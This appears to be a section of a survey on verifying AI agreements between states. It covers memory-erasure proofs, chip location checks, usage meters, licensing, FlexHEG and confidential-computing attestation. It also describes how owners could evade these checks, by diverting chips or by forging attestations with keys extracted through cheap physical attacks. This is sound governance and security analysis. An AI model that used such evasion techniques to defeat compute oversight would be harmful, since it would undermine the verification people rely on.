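The check is called a proof of secure erasure. The verifier sends a random number, from which the machine calculates enough values to fill its memory. The verifier then asks for the values at random locations and allows too little time to recalculate them. A machine that answers correctly must have been storing the values, which leaves no room for anything else.

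*Memory Wipes* reports experiments by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm. Its engineers assumed that a machine has a thousandth of a second to answer. Their test processor could calculate about 40,900 hashes in that time, so they used values that take at least 65,536 hashes to recreate. Most of the work goes into calculating intermediate values that the machine then discards. In one case, it discarded about 2,000 times as many values as it kept.

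Amodo estimates, from speeds measured on a server with H200 chips, that erasing the working memory of one unit of NVIDIA's newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes. Erasing the unit's 15 terabytes of disk storage could take over 24 hours, because disks are much slower. If the prover erased the memory every week, it would lose about 0.4 per cent of its computing time, or 14 per cent if it also erased the disks.

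All the connected machines have to erase their memory at the same time, because an operator could otherwise move the data from one to another. Some memory can't be erased because it holds the software that runs the check. Amodo aims to keep this below a gibibyte, which could hold a model of about 500 million parameters at 16 bits each but is far too small for a frontier model.

### Amodo's pilot

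Amodo is also "creating" a pilot that combines network taps and DiFR on a rack of NVIDIA H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, published after 28 July 2026. The statement gives no results, so re-execution remains "demonstrated" rather than "piloted".

The erasure work has produced more results. Amodo's engineers built a working version on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, where it erased more than 1,900 of about 2,000 megabytes of memory and an attached disk. They measured how fast the processors in the H200 server could generate the values, then calculated the GB200 figure from those measurements. Amodo has corrected its first published figures, which had left out part of a security requirement.

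Amodo plans to erase several disks in parallel and to clear the memory in network switches, but has done neither yet. It lists packet hashing, power analysis and tap design as current work. Its published tests measure speed and do not include attempts to cheat. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a separate site for adversarial tests.

### A machine that both sides accept

The machine that re-runs the work has to process the prover's weights and its customers' data. The prover will worry that the machine leaks secrets, and the verifier will worry that it gives false verdicts. Baker and colleagues say that small clusters that both sides can physically secure still have to be built.

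A single machine trusted by both sides may be unrealistic. According to Cankaya's system draft, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rivals could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya instead proposes at least three small clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each would receive the same data and repeat the same work. The system would release a verdict only if the clusters' results agreed, so each side would need to trust only its own cluster.

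Cankaya would put the clusters inside the prover's data centre, under guard and cut off from outside networks. Three server racks might be enough. With the clusters on site, the prover's secrets would never leave its building, but every monitored data centre would need its own secure area. A shared site would mean fewer places to guard, but the prover would have to send it encrypted copies of its most sensitive data. Cankaya leaves open the choice of site and how to install and power the machines securely.

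Each side would also need a supplier it trusts, since a Chinese verifier might distrust NVIDIA's chips and an American one Huawei's. Cankaya proposes that a fast commercial chip repeat the calculation without access to the declared output, while a much simpler device, made in the verifier's own country, compares the two outputs. Emulating the prover's chip on an ordinary processor would widen the choice of suppliers further, but would be slower.

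The clusters should share as little hardware and software as possible, so that one flaw does not affect them all. They must still produce identical results, or ordinary rounding differences would be mistaken for real disagreements, so this arrangement depends on the work on exact reproduction. Even then, a mismatch could come from a hardware fault rather than a false declaration, and a compromised machine could produce deliberate faults to leak information one bit at a time. The parties would have to agree beforehand how many faults to tolerate and how to investigate the rest.

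## Hardware-enabled mechanisms

The methods described so far check the prover's chips from outside, with cameras, power sensors, network taps or a second set of machines. A chip with a hardware-enabled mechanism could itself report to a verifier. Depending on the design, it could report its location, how many operations it has performed or which other chips it works with. Some designs would also stop the chip if its owner broke the rules.

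*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the main options, drawing on an August 2024 workshop. Few chips would need these mechanisms, because high-end AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips as of 2023. But hardware changes take a long time to reach commercial production, so O'Gara and colleagues want researchers to prepare a set of tools now and let governments and developers decide later whether to use them.

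### Checking location by signal delay

No signal travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer a message limits how far away it can be. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered, and the fresh random number prevents anyone from preparing the answer in advance. Because the reply time covers the journey in both directions, the landmark halves it:

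maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 750 km of the landmark. If the landmark is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least about 17 milliseconds. Each additional landmark gives another circle, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

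Slow cables, busy networks and the time the chip takes to sign its reply all delay the response. Delay can make a chip seem farther away than it is but never nearer, so a smuggler gains nothing by adding more. However, an honest owner with a poor connection may be unable to show that its chips are inside the permitted area.

Ansari cites Brass and Aarne's estimate that the method would need only several dozen landmark servers and would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. NVIDIA's H100 already has a protected area that could run the software. The check depends on the chip's private key staying secret. Ansari rates the software version as near-term, but finds that a version with strong protection against tampering still needs research and development.

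It is also imprecise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate by CSET, a Washington research centre, that the accuracy is about 20 miles (32 km) at best. An unexplained delay of only 0.2 milliseconds can cause an error that large. Johor Bahru in Malaysia is less than 20 miles from Singapore, so the check could place a chip in the wrong country. It can usually show which part of the world a chip is in, which is most of what export control officials want to know, but a treaty inspector would have to visit to confirm that a chip is in a particular declared building.

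A chip that is switched off or disconnected does not respond. If 1 per cent of 100,000 chips are broken, in storage or in transit at any time, 1,000 chips will not respond, and the verifier cannot tell from the timing which of them have been diverted. The agreement would need a rule for chips that do not respond, such as an inspection after a certain number of days. Brass and Aarne describe a stricter option, "region locking", in which a chip stops working if it cannot confirm its location.

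### NVIDIA's location software

NVIDIA has already built a version of this location check. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes it as optional software that customers install themselves, which uses the chips' confidential computing features and does not rely on GPS. NVIDIA presented it as a service for data centre operators to monitor the health and inventory of their chips, and planned to offer it first on its Blackwell chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the company announced the tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. NVIDIA confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country chips were in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling.

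By the end of 2026 NVIDIA was openly using the tool against smuggling. On 30 November it said that neoclouds (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use it. The company's stated aim was to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software covers more than 100,000 data centre chips and uses server readings and signal delay to check whether they are at authorised locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News reports that NVIDIA gave no start date for the requirement.

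The requirement matters because a customer who plans to divert chips is unlikely to install tracking software voluntarily. But it applies to only one type of customer, and a buyer who resells chips can stop using the software. NVIDIA would then see that the chips had stopped reporting, but it would not know where they went.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring checks on exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version of the Chip Security Act, *S. 1705* (2025), on 8 May 2025. A week later, a bipartisan group led by Bill Huizenga introduced the House version, *Chip Security Act* (2025). Both bills would require the Secretary of Commerce to set standards for "chip security mechanisms".

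Despite its name, such a mechanism need not be part of the chip. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a revised text from July 2025, lists several that would qualify:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic certificates from a company with its headquarters in the United States that it still controls all the chips;
- location checks through a trusted landmark server;
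- other mechanisms that the Secretary accepts.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version of the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us (*Chip Security Act*). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's main requirement: within a year of the Act becoming law, exported chips would need a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether anyone has illegally diverted them, using techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect. That wording favours software and audits over new hardware. Rehman, who has no legal experience, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date could move chips before the auditors arrive.

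The Act gained support in the autumn. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported on 13 November that House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a growing consensus on limiting chip exports to China. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip bills on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this was the last approval needed to attach the Act and two other export control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. As of 4 December, the defence bill had not been published and the Act was not yet law.

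The Act would give the US government evidence about American chips abroad, but it would not give other governments evidence about chips in the United States, and it would not cover chips that Huawei makes in China. It could still produce the first large public record of how often location checks fail or raise false alarms, which negotiators of a mutual agreement would need.

### Usage meters

A usage meter counts the operations a chip performs and signs the total. In compute accounting, a secure meter would replace the verifier's estimate of utilisation with a measurement. At the example site with 10,000 chips and 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP of declared work, if the meters totalled 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP, only 0.1 × 10^25 FLOP would be unexplained, too little for the forbidden run of 10^25 FLOP. The verifier would still have to check whether the declared work is genuine and whether the chips repeated any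 calculations, because a meter counts repetitions too.

The H100 already has counters for FLOP, memory accesses, power and the traffic on its connections. Using these counters is the cheapest way to build a meter, but engineers designed them to find faults, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware can access them. Ansari considers them the weakest option against a dishonest owner and suggests using them for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate.

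James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute has proposed a more secure design with thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip. Each block controls a piece of circuitry that the chip needs, and holds a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works. A block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. If an owner disabled one block, all the others would still restrict the chip. However, no single protective barrier surrounds the blocks, and Ansari doubts that a block of 40,000 transistors has enough room for defences against physical attacks.

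### Offline licensing

The same blocks could enforce licences. A chip with offline licensing works only while it holds a valid licence, which is a short message signed by an authority. The chip checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuitry. It also generates a new random number that the next licence must contain, so its owner cannot reuse an old licence. The chip does not need a connection to the authority, because someone can deliver the licence by other means.

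A licence might allow a chip to perform 10^21 FLOP, which an H100 running at 40 per cent of its rated speed would use up in about 29 days. A site with 10,000 such chips, each with one licence, could perform at most 10^25 FLOP before it needed new licences. The authority would know this ceiling without monitoring the site. It would not know whether the chips had been used to answer chatbot queries or for one large training run, so licensing does more to limit cheating than to reveal it.

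When a licence expires, Petrie's blocks would introduce faults that make the chip useless. A RAND report instead proposes reducing the chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance. The RAND proposal resembles Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks features of Intel's processors for customers who pay. Newsroom America reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, will introduce a bill in the new year that goes further than the Act. It would require a licence to operate advanced chips, with a check before a chip can connect.

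### Limits on links between chips

Training depends on fast links between chips, so a verifier who knows which chips can communicate at high speed can tell how large a run they could do together. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting these links so that only chips in an approved group can communicate. This would provide evidence of how an operator has configured a cluster, and rules could cap the number of chips in a group. Encryption would also make the model's weights harder to steal, which gives operators their own reason to want it.

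A related proposal would keep links fast inside an approved group but restrict them to less than 1 gigabyte per second outside it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 2 terabytes. Sending one copy over a single link at 1 gigabyte per second would take about 33 minutes, compared with a few seconds over the H100's fast links. The limit would severely slow ordinary training, but decentralised methods exchange data much less often. The developers of INTELLECT-1, a model trained with such methods, synchronised their machines only once every 38 minutes. Start-ups have used these methods for models of up to 10 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest commercial ones, and it is unclear whether the methods can keep up with the frontier.

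Ansari found no quantitative analysis of which speed limit would prevent frontier training and still permit legitimate scientific computing. Without that analysis, negotiators could not set the limit, and the whole mechanism depends on it.

### FlexHEG

Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG) combine all these functions in one design. Petrie and colleagues propose putting a guarantee processor next to the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. All the AI chip's instructions and data pass through the guarantee processor, which checks them against the agreed rules and encrypts whatever leaves the enclosure. The rules are software, so the parties could change them without replacing the chips.

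The guarantee processor could sign claims about how much computation a training run took, which data and training techniques the developer used, and under what conditions a model runs. Through compute accounting, it could also support negative claims, for instance that a group of chips did no training during a month. These claims would cover most of the verification of computation that the consensus documents call for, but only on chips that have a guarantee processor.

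Sensors in the enclosure would detect an attempt to open it. The device would then erase its secret keys, so that an owner who got inside could not use the chip to sign convincing reports. It might also blow tiny fuses to disable the chip permanently. The sensors would have to be very reliable, because a false trigger could destroy an honest operator's expensive chip.

Protection concentrated in one place is easier to strengthen than Petrie's scattered blocks, but a single flaw could defeat it. Sending all traffic through a second processor may also slow the AI chip, and Ansari found no published work on how much. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible, but they expect that early versions may have to compromise on security and support only simpler rules, and that strong physical protection could take several years.

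### How long the new hardware would take

Only some of these functions can reach chips that companies have already sold. The rest have to wait for new hardware.

| Mechanism | Chips already sold | Ansari's rating | Maturity grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location by signal delay | Software can add it to recent NVIDIA chips | Near-term | Deployed for monitoring customers' chips |
| Usage meter | Software can read existing counters; a secure meter needs new chips | Requires R&D | Proposed |
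| Offline licensing | A secure version needs new chips | Requires R&D | Proposed |
| Link limits | Operators can restrict network equipment; limits inside the chip need new chips | Near-term outside the chip, speculative inside it | Proposed |
| FlexHEG | Needs new hardware | Requires R&D | Proposed |

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering. Operators would then need another four years to install enough of the new chips. A programme that began at the end of 2026 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until then, verifiers would have to deal with a mix of chips with and without metering, and a state that wanted to cheat would use the older ones.

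These delays affect on-chip metering, proof of training and hardware off-switches. Of the 20 mechanisms that Ansari rated in April 2026, these three were among the most important for verifying a treaty, and all still required research and development. The mechanisms in the top readiness category are mostly monitoring and administrative tools, such as cloud billing records, export controls and rules on reporting large training runs. Physical inspection is the only verification method in that category, and it involves no special hardware.

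Ansari also warns that governments can require such mechanisms only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips. That period may be over by the time the mechanisms are developed. A meter built only into NVIDIA's chips would already miss much of what China can do with Huawei's. A mutual agreement would need either Huawei to build equivalent functions into its chips or a separate device that works with both companies' chips.

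### The dispute over built-in controls

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, questioned whether tracking can work, calling the Chip Security Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. His account appears in Newsroom America, which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. NVIDIA did not respond to a request to confirm it. Independent experts had already told Reuters that much of the necessary technology was built into NVIDIA's chips. NVIDIA now requires some customers to use its own location software, so it is hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, though it is still reasonable to argue this about meters and off-switches that nobody has built.

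Chipmakers might even benefit. O'Gara and colleagues argue that if governments could reliably see where chips went, they would have less reason to extend export controls to countries that smugglers operate through, and companies could keep selling there. Chipmakers could also enforce their terms of service, for instance against customers who buy cheaper gaming chips in bulk to train AI models. O'Gara and colleagues concede that governments would need extremely high confidence in the technology before relaxing existing controls.

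Security flaws are a more serious problem. A control that can disable a chip is useful to anyone who wants to sabotage a rival's data centres, and a flaw in circuitry is harder to repair than one in software. Petrie's blocks contain a fixed public key and a fixed circuit that checks one type of digital signature. If researchers broke that type of signature, or someone stole the authority's private key, the owner could not install a fix. FlexHEG's rules would be easier to update, but the parties would have to prevent malicious updates.

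Another weakness is that the owner has physical access to the chips. The RAND report finds that the H100's existing security features do not protect the chip's own operation from physical attack. Ansari argues in reply that altering thousands of chips one by one is implausible even for a state. That argument holds for attacks that must be repeated on every chip, but it fails if opening one chip reveals a secret that all of them share, so each chip needs its own keys.

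China's government has objected to the controls. In the summer of 2025 its regulators summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a chip the company sold in China. According to Fortune (2025), they referred to the proposals in Congress and cited unnamed American experts as saying that NVIDIA had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. The Decoder reports that NVIDIA vehemently denied that its products contained backdoors. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the plan to add the Chip Security Act and two other measures to the defence bill, calling the curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026).

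Beijing's suspicion is understandable even if NVIDIA's denial is true, because American lawmakers have openly proposed such functions. Other countries have reason to worry too. Ansari points out that remote disablement would give the few states that produce chips power over all those that import them. The IAEA, by contrast, works with the consent of its member states and cannot shut down a reactor remotely. Petrie and colleagues themselves doubt that fully automatic enforcement on the chip is feasible, partly because states would see it as a violation of their sovereignty.

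Some proposals would share the power by requiring all or most of a group of governments to approve a licence. If approval must be unanimous, any one government can stop everybody's chips by refusing to sign, but if a majority is enough, an alliance can shut down its rivals' chips. Nobody has designed such a system in detail, and Ansari lists how to handle a government that fails to respond as an unanswered question.

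In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) defends hardware controls from the point of view of countries that depend on foreign computing. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, prefers safeguards on chips to restrictions on downloadable models, which many countries rely on because they cannot train their own. But Gomes wants the safeguards to be part of a multilateral system with an institution like the IAEA.

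### Whose hardware counts as evidence

A signed report is only as trustworthy as the companies and governments that could have influenced the device. Suppose the United States and China have agreed to notify each other of large training runs, and an American data centre with NVIDIA chips sends China a signed report that it has done no undeclared training. The valid signature shows that the report was signed with a key NVIDIA installed. But NVIDIA is subject to American law, and the US government might have ordered it to install firmware that omits certain work from reports, or to keep copies of the keys. China could therefore learn almost nothing from a report that the US government considers excellent evidence.

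Washington would have the same doubt about a report from Huawei's chips in China. NVIDIA's chips in China differ because the verifier's side made them, while the prover controls the building. Washington might trust the design but would worry about tampering. Beijing would worry that a device it cannot fully inspect was collecting secrets or could shut down the data centre.

Open designs are meant to narrow this gap. Petrie and colleagues recommend basing the guarantee processor on OpenTitan or Caliptra, which are published designs for the part of a chip that stores keys and checks firmware. Engineers from both countries could examine the circuits and code for hidden functions before accepting them. They would also have far less to examine in a small separate processor than in an AI chip with 80 billion transistors. The AI chip's maker would not want to publish its design.

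To check that the factory followed the published design, the two sides could pick finished devices at random, cut them open and compare the circuits with the plans. As with re-execution, a few hundred samples would probably include an altered device even if only 1 per cent were affected. If a flaw were inserted across a whole production run, a few samples would be enough, provided that the examiners could recognise it. The sampling would have to continue after installation, because an owner could then swap or modify the devices.

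The nuclear precedent that Cankaya cites suggests that this will be difficult, because rivals came to trust only extremely simple chips. A guarantee processor would be considerably more complicated, since it has to keep up with everything that enters and leaves an AI chip.

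## Confidential computing and attestation

Many AI chips and server processors on sale today support confidential computing, which runs code in a protected area called a trusted execution environment. They can also produce signed reports, called attestations, which a verifier could use as evidence about a safety test or a training run without waiting for new hardware.

### How attestation works

1. The manufacturer fixes a private key inside the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The private key should never leave the chip.
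2. At start-up, the device hashes its firmware and software. The result is its measurement.
3. The device signs a report containing the measurement. The report can include other data, such as a random number from the verifier, which shows that the report is new.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate, then compares the measurement with the value it expects.
5. If everything matches, the customer encrypts its data so that only the protected area can read it, and sends it.

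One measurement can cover many pieces of software. A common method updates it each time the device loads another component:

new measurement = hash(old measurement, hash(component))

A change to any component therefore changes the final value, and so does loading the components in a different order.

The verifier needs a reliable source for the expected value. NVIDIA supplies reference values for its own products and runs an online service that checks reports. For other software, a verifier with the source code can rebuild the program and calculate the value itself. Without the code, a match shows only that the device loaded the version the vendor approved. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's confidential computing system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

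### From one processor to many GPUs

Attestation describes the software at start-up, and memory encryption protects the computation that follows. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the server's operating system never holds. The hardware is also meant to detect tampering with the memory (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*).

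Most AI computation runs on GPUs, so the protection has to cover them too. NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper chips, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025). The GPU starts in a confidential state and releases its encryption keys only after it passes attestation. The CPU and GPU then encrypt the data they exchange and pass it through a staging area in ordinary memory. In servers with several Blackwell GPUs, the GPUs also encrypt traffic on the fast links between them.

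The protection does not yet extend efficiently from one server to another. In confidential mode, a GPU cannot use the direct connection that normally carries data to GPUs in other servers, so the data must go through both servers' processors. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the resulting delay, but it would matter for large training runs, because 30,000 GPUs would fill 3,750 servers at eight per server.

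NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* list the H20, which the company sold in China, as a supported chip. Some of the American chips in Chinese data centres could therefore already produce attestations.

### What an attestation leaves open

A valid attestation is evidence that a certain kind of device loaded certain software. It gives no information about other devices. If a state has 10,000 chips and sends the verifier correct reports from 9,000, the remaining 1,000 could be training a forbidden model. The verifier would notice the missing reports only if it knew how many chips the state had.

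Even a single chip can do other work at other times. Confidential mode is a setting, which Asad and Grunseid turned on and off to compare speeds on the same machine. An operator could run an approved safety test in confidential mode in the morning and train an undeclared model in ordinary mode in the afternoon, and the morning's attestation would still be correct.

Baker and colleagues suggest closing this gap with on-chip security features that ensure each chip logs traces of its activity for confidential analysis. This could eventually leave a smaller margin of error than external sensors do. But researchers still have to work out how trusted system software can identify the code a chip ran, and locate the model and data, when the operator is trying to disguise them.

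An attestation also does not establish where a device is, so a user cannot tell whether a server is in a reputable data centre or an attacker's basement. Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers behind the 2025 findings described below, made this point to Goodin (2025) in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*.

Attestation is therefore best suited to showing that evaluation results are authentic and that the deployed model is the tested one, two of the claims that the consensus documents would require. It can also help show that a declared training run used particular code, but it cannot by itself show that no undeclared run took place.

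### Speed and current use

Confidential mode would be of little use for verification if it made AI systems much slower. Early results on NVIDIA's chips were encouraging. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) found an average slowdown of less than 9 per cent for inference, and almost none for a model with 70 billion parameters on an H100.

Results from 2026 vary more. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two smaller models on a server rented from Google Cloud. With requests arriving at a fixed rate, the models produced about 15 and 17 per cent less text per second in confidential mode than in ordinary mode. Users also waited 22 and 28 per cent longer for the first word. The researchers had turned off Secure Boot, which is meant to block unapproved software at start-up, so the tested configuration was not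 fully secured.

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, traced much of the delay on newer B200 chips to the way software sends instructions to the GPU. Each instruction takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode:

extra time per step ≈ number of instructions × 12 microseconds

One program sent about 185 instructions per step, which should add 2.2 milliseconds. The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds, on a step that otherwise took 4.51. Software that bundles the instructions avoids most of this delay. Another large delay came from software that stopped the GPU while copying each result back to the processor. Some of the slowdown Wang and colleagues found may have similar causes, but they did not take the detailed measurements needed to show this.

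| Work on B200 chips, from Asad and Grunseid | Slowdown in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Inference on one chip, software as supplied | 34–39% |
| Inference on one chip, adjusted software | Usually about 1% or less; 6.5% at worst |
| Inference on eight chips, 229-billion-parameter model | About 3%; 14% when answers are short |
| Training on eight chips, 16-bit format | 11–13% |
| Training on eight chips, 8-bit format | 24% |

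Short answers are slower because the GPUs exchange most of their data while processing the question. Multiple-choice safety tests would probably be near the slow end. For training, a slowdown of 11 to 13 per cent would add about 11 to 13 days to a 10^26 FLOP run on 30,000 H100s. The delay could be longer because such a run also depends on the connections between servers.

Confidential mode would also affect other verification methods. With unadjusted software, one B200 drew 543 watts in confidential mode instead of 687, because it was waiting more often. A verifier with power sensors would therefore need separate recordings of permitted work in this mode. NVIDIA also disables its detailed profiling tools in confidential mode to prevent leaks, so a verifier could not use them to see what a chip was doing.

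Some widely used services already depend on confidential computing. Goodin reports that Meta uses AMD's SEV-SNP to protect AI features in WhatsApp, and that the messaging service Signal uses Intel's older SGX to protect users' contact data. Anthropic has described how it might protect chatbot conversations in a similar way.

### Attestable audits

A safety evaluation has to keep both the developer's model and the auditor's questions secret. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to run the evaluation in protected hardware that neither side can inspect.

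The protected machine starts from a published software image, generates a new key pair and attests to both the image and its public key. The developer and the auditor each check this attestation. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions. The machine runs the test in a further restricted area, so that neither the model nor the test program can interfere with the measurements. It releases one overall result and a signed statement containing the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. A public log stores the statement.

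A second procedure connects the result to the model that people use. When the developer loads a model into a protected machine to answer users, the machine compares the model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the audited model and its score. A user who receives a harmful answer could show a regulator that the audited model produced it.

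Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests of general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. The protected area ran on an ordinary processor without a GPU, so they had to compress the model to 4-bit numbers. The compressed model scored 51.4 per cent on the knowledge test, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed model on a GPU.

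| | Protected processor | Ordinary processor | Ordinary GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The protected test cost 2.2 times as much as the same test on an ordinary processor and, judging by the prices, about 48 times as much as the test on a GPU. The paper's summary gives the second ratio as 21.7, but that figure compares the ordinary processor with the GPU. A test that generates a million tokens would take more than six days on the protected processor and less than an hour and a half on the GPU.

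Most of this cost comes from not using a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with confidential GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as normal inference, and noted that such GPUs could not yet work together. A year later, Asad and Grunseid ran a 397-billion-parameter model across eight GPUs in confidential mode. They measured only speed, but their results suggest that model size no longer has to prevent a protected audit.

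The prototype can sign a statement that the compressed model came from the full one, which lets a developer have the smaller model tested and deploy the larger. But the two models' knowledge scores differ, so the compressed model's result on a test of dangerous abilities might not hold for the full model.

Both sides also have to trust the company that makes the protected hardware, which was Amazon in the prototype. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several companies' hardware, so that each party can rely on the attestation it trusts most. But this puts the model and the questions on every platform, and a flaw in any one could expose them. Two rival states would therefore have to choose between more confidence in the result and better protection for their secrets.

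The prototype is rated "demonstrated", one grade below the confidential evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined. Casper and Mindermann still list secure infrastructure for evaluations as a research area.

### The 2025 findings on physical access

In autumn 2025, several research groups showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat the main confidential computing products. KU Leuven reported that its researchers and colleagues in Birmingham had extracted sensitive information from servers protected by Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV, using equipment that cost less than 50 euros. In October, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University extended similar results on an older Intel platform to the latest server processors.

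SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that the researchers also obtained attestation keys, which let them run AI work unprotected while it appeared protected. The weakness also affected NVIDIA's GPUs because they depend on Intel and AMD processors.

| Product | Affected hardware | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX and TDX | Xeon processors from the third generation to Xeon 6 | Physical attacks of this type are out of scope |
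| AMD SEV-SNP | EPYC processors, including the recent Zen 5 generation | Out of scope; no fix planned |
| NVIDIA Confidential Computing | H100, H200, B100 and B200 | Physical controls reduce the risk |

Intel told Goodin that fully protecting memory against physical attacks would require significant cost trade-offs, and that it was still looking for a better balance. AMD pointed to the other layers of security in modern data centres. It had given the Leuven researchers much the same answer in its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. But AMD sometimes fixes problems it considers out of scope. In December 2025 it released updates for a different weakness that required physical access to exploit, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

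Customers could easily have misunderstood what they were buying. Goodin found that none of the three companies made the exclusion prominent, and that NVIDIA had claimed to protect against "anyone with physical access to the servers". Meta said that additional protections in WhatsApp would stop an attacker from impersonating its servers, but did not dispute that an attacker could extract secrets from the AMD hardware.

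Attackers can exploit some weaknesses without physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes a 2026 finding that a malicious cloud operator could read protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestations using software alone. Vendors can often fix such flaws with updates. Because a measurement identifies the software version, a verifier can reject reports from machines that have not installed the fix.

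### When the owner is the attacker

Cloud customers can often accept that vendors exclude physical attacks from the threats they protect against, but a treaty has to assume such attacks because the party being verified owns the machine. Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that protected hardware separates the roles of running the chip, securing it and controlling the data. In a commercial cloud, these roles belong to the cloud company, the chipmaker and the customer respectively. When an American data centre with NVIDIA chips reports to China, the first two roles are both on the American side, so an audit would put any secret test questions supplied by China at risk. The American developer's model would be at less risk because it stays on machines that its own side controls.

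The October findings also weaken the argument that a state could not tamper with thousands of chips. According to Goodin, someone who obtained an Intel attestation key in this way could use it to vouch for machines without Intel's protection. An owner might therefore need to compromise only one server to produce false reports about many.

One response is to accept reports only from known machines. After learning of the earlier findings, the blockchain service Secret Network limited participation to a list of trusted operators and stopped admitting new ones. The researchers proposed adding location checks to attestation. Under a treaty, inspectors would have to examine each listed machine and then ensure that nobody opened it. NVIDIA's recommended physical controls would help only if the verifier could trust the guards and cameras, or if a tamper-resistant enclosure like FlexHEG's protected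 the whole machine.

Baker and colleagues warn that insecure chips may have to be replaced before on-chip features can support an agreement. They call for open, thoroughly vetted designs for secure start-up, confidential computing and tamper-proofing, and chipmakers would then have to adopt them. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against physical attacks by states as an open challenge. Attestation from the prover's own chips is therefore only "proposed" as evidence between rival states, although the products it relies on are in daily use.

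### What newer hardware changes

The next improvements mostly concern speed. A new standard called TDISP will let a GPU or network card join the protected area directly, so data won't have to pass through ordinary memory first. NVIDIA's *Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* includes the standard in its design, and Intel (2026) lists its own technology for connecting devices, TDX Connect. Asad and Grunseid expect fast connections between servers to work in confidential mode if both the GPU and the network card support TDISP, which would make large protected training runs more practical. The system they tested did not yet support TDISP.

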